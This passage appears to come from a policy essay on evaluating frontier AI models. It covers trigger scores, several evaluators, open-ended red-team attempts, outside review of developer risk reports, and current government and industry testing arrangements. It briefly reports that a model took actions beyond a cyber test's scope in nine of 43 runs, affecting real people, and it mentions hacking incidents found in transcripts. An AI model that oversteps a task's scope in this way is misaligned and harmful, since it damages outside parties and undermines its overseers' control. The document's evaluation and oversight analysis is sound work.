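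The trigger also has to change with the protocol. An 80% trigger chosen for a weak scaffold may be far too high or too low for a better one, depending on what the trigger was meant to match. The evaluator should set and justify the new value before testing the next model.

One option is to use several evaluators and count the highest valid result. This fits the idea that each score is a lower bound, and it protects against a mistake by any single evaluator. If three evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. However, this approach also produces more false alarms. If each evaluator independently has a 5% chance of wrongly putting a safe model above the trigger, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%.

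Evaluators are less independent when they share code. Before strict precautions depend on the highest score, someone other than the developer or the evaluator who reported it should rerun the same setup to correct for luck.

The rule also gives developers a reason to admit fewer evaluators, since each new one can only raise the official result, so someone other than the developer has to decide how many get access. For comparisons over time, at least one evaluator must keep running a fixed setup alongside its newer ones, because a rising maximum could reflect better models, better evaluators or more attempts.

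An evaluator first runs the standard protocol. A second team then makes an open-ended attempt to beat the score, using any scaffold, tools and token budget that a realistic attacker could use. In the example, C's setup might give a standard score of 66%, and the second team would try to reach E's 73% or higher.

The two scores don't conflict, because rankings use the standard one and the trigger uses the higher valid one. Disputes are more likely to be about the second team's effort. If the team finds nothing, the developer will treat that as reassuring, but a critic will ask how hard it tried. The rules therefore need a minimum budget of time, computing and expertise, matched to the attackers in question, and the team should publish what it tried. A referee can then decide whether the search was adequate.

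This design is the easiest to update. Nobody needs to compare the open-ended scores across years, so the second team can adopt a new scaffold as soon as it appears. The standard protocol can adopt the most useful improvements later, with the evaluator running both versions for a period. This design costs more than a single official test, and skilled engineers are scarce, but it is the only one of the four that measures both things people want from a score.

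One option is for the developer to test its own model and an outside reviewer to check the work. The developer knows its model best and can test it during training, months before an outsider could. The reviewer can catch errors at modest cost. According to METR (2026), the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and METR published an updated review alongside its original so that readers could see what had changed.

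Review can help before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic's first search for the hacking incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

But a reviewer who reads only C's report can't discover E's 73%. The reviewer needs the power to rescore outputs and order new runs, though the developer still makes the decision. When the developer changes its protocol, the reviewer should ask it to test at least a few models under both the old and new versions. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of a change in score comes from the new protocol and how much from a change in capability.

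### What institutions do now

Most current arrangements resemble developer testing with outside review, with some government testing alongside.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed how Anthropic's August report handled misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

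A conclusion that depends on models' limited capability will weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions. They started the review before Anthropic announced that it would give METR employee-like access. That access covers six people, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

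A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and drew on extensive private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No outside body has the job of resolving this disagreement, so the decision stays with Anthropic.

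Some government institutes run their own tests, including the UK's AISI, which tested Mythos 5 with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its hacking tests, but no longer does so by default. The change is sensible, but a model with internet access can look things up, so AISI's scores from before and after the change may not be comparable unless some tests are run under both conditions.

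In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release. The government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, an executive order required the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order gave CAISI no role. The same agencies were to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release.

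The White House's evaluation framework could become a canonical protocol, but outsiders can't examine it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but did not release it publicly. Secrecy can make a test harder to train for, but the largest developers have already reviewed this framework, while smaller developers and independent researchers can't check whether its methods are sound.

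In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, they are to form internal safety teams and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

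So the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dated commitments don't specify a benchmark, an evaluation method or a trigger score, and they have no rule for what happens if an auditor disagrees with the company.

None of these arrangements sets a binding evaluation method. California's Senate Bill 53 is legally binding, but it requires large developers only to publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds they use and how they assess them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes both that provision and the EU Code's requirement for measurable risk tiers, which developers also define themselves. A developer in C's position could comply with the California provision by following its own published method, even if that method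 produced the 66% and another evaluator had found 73%.
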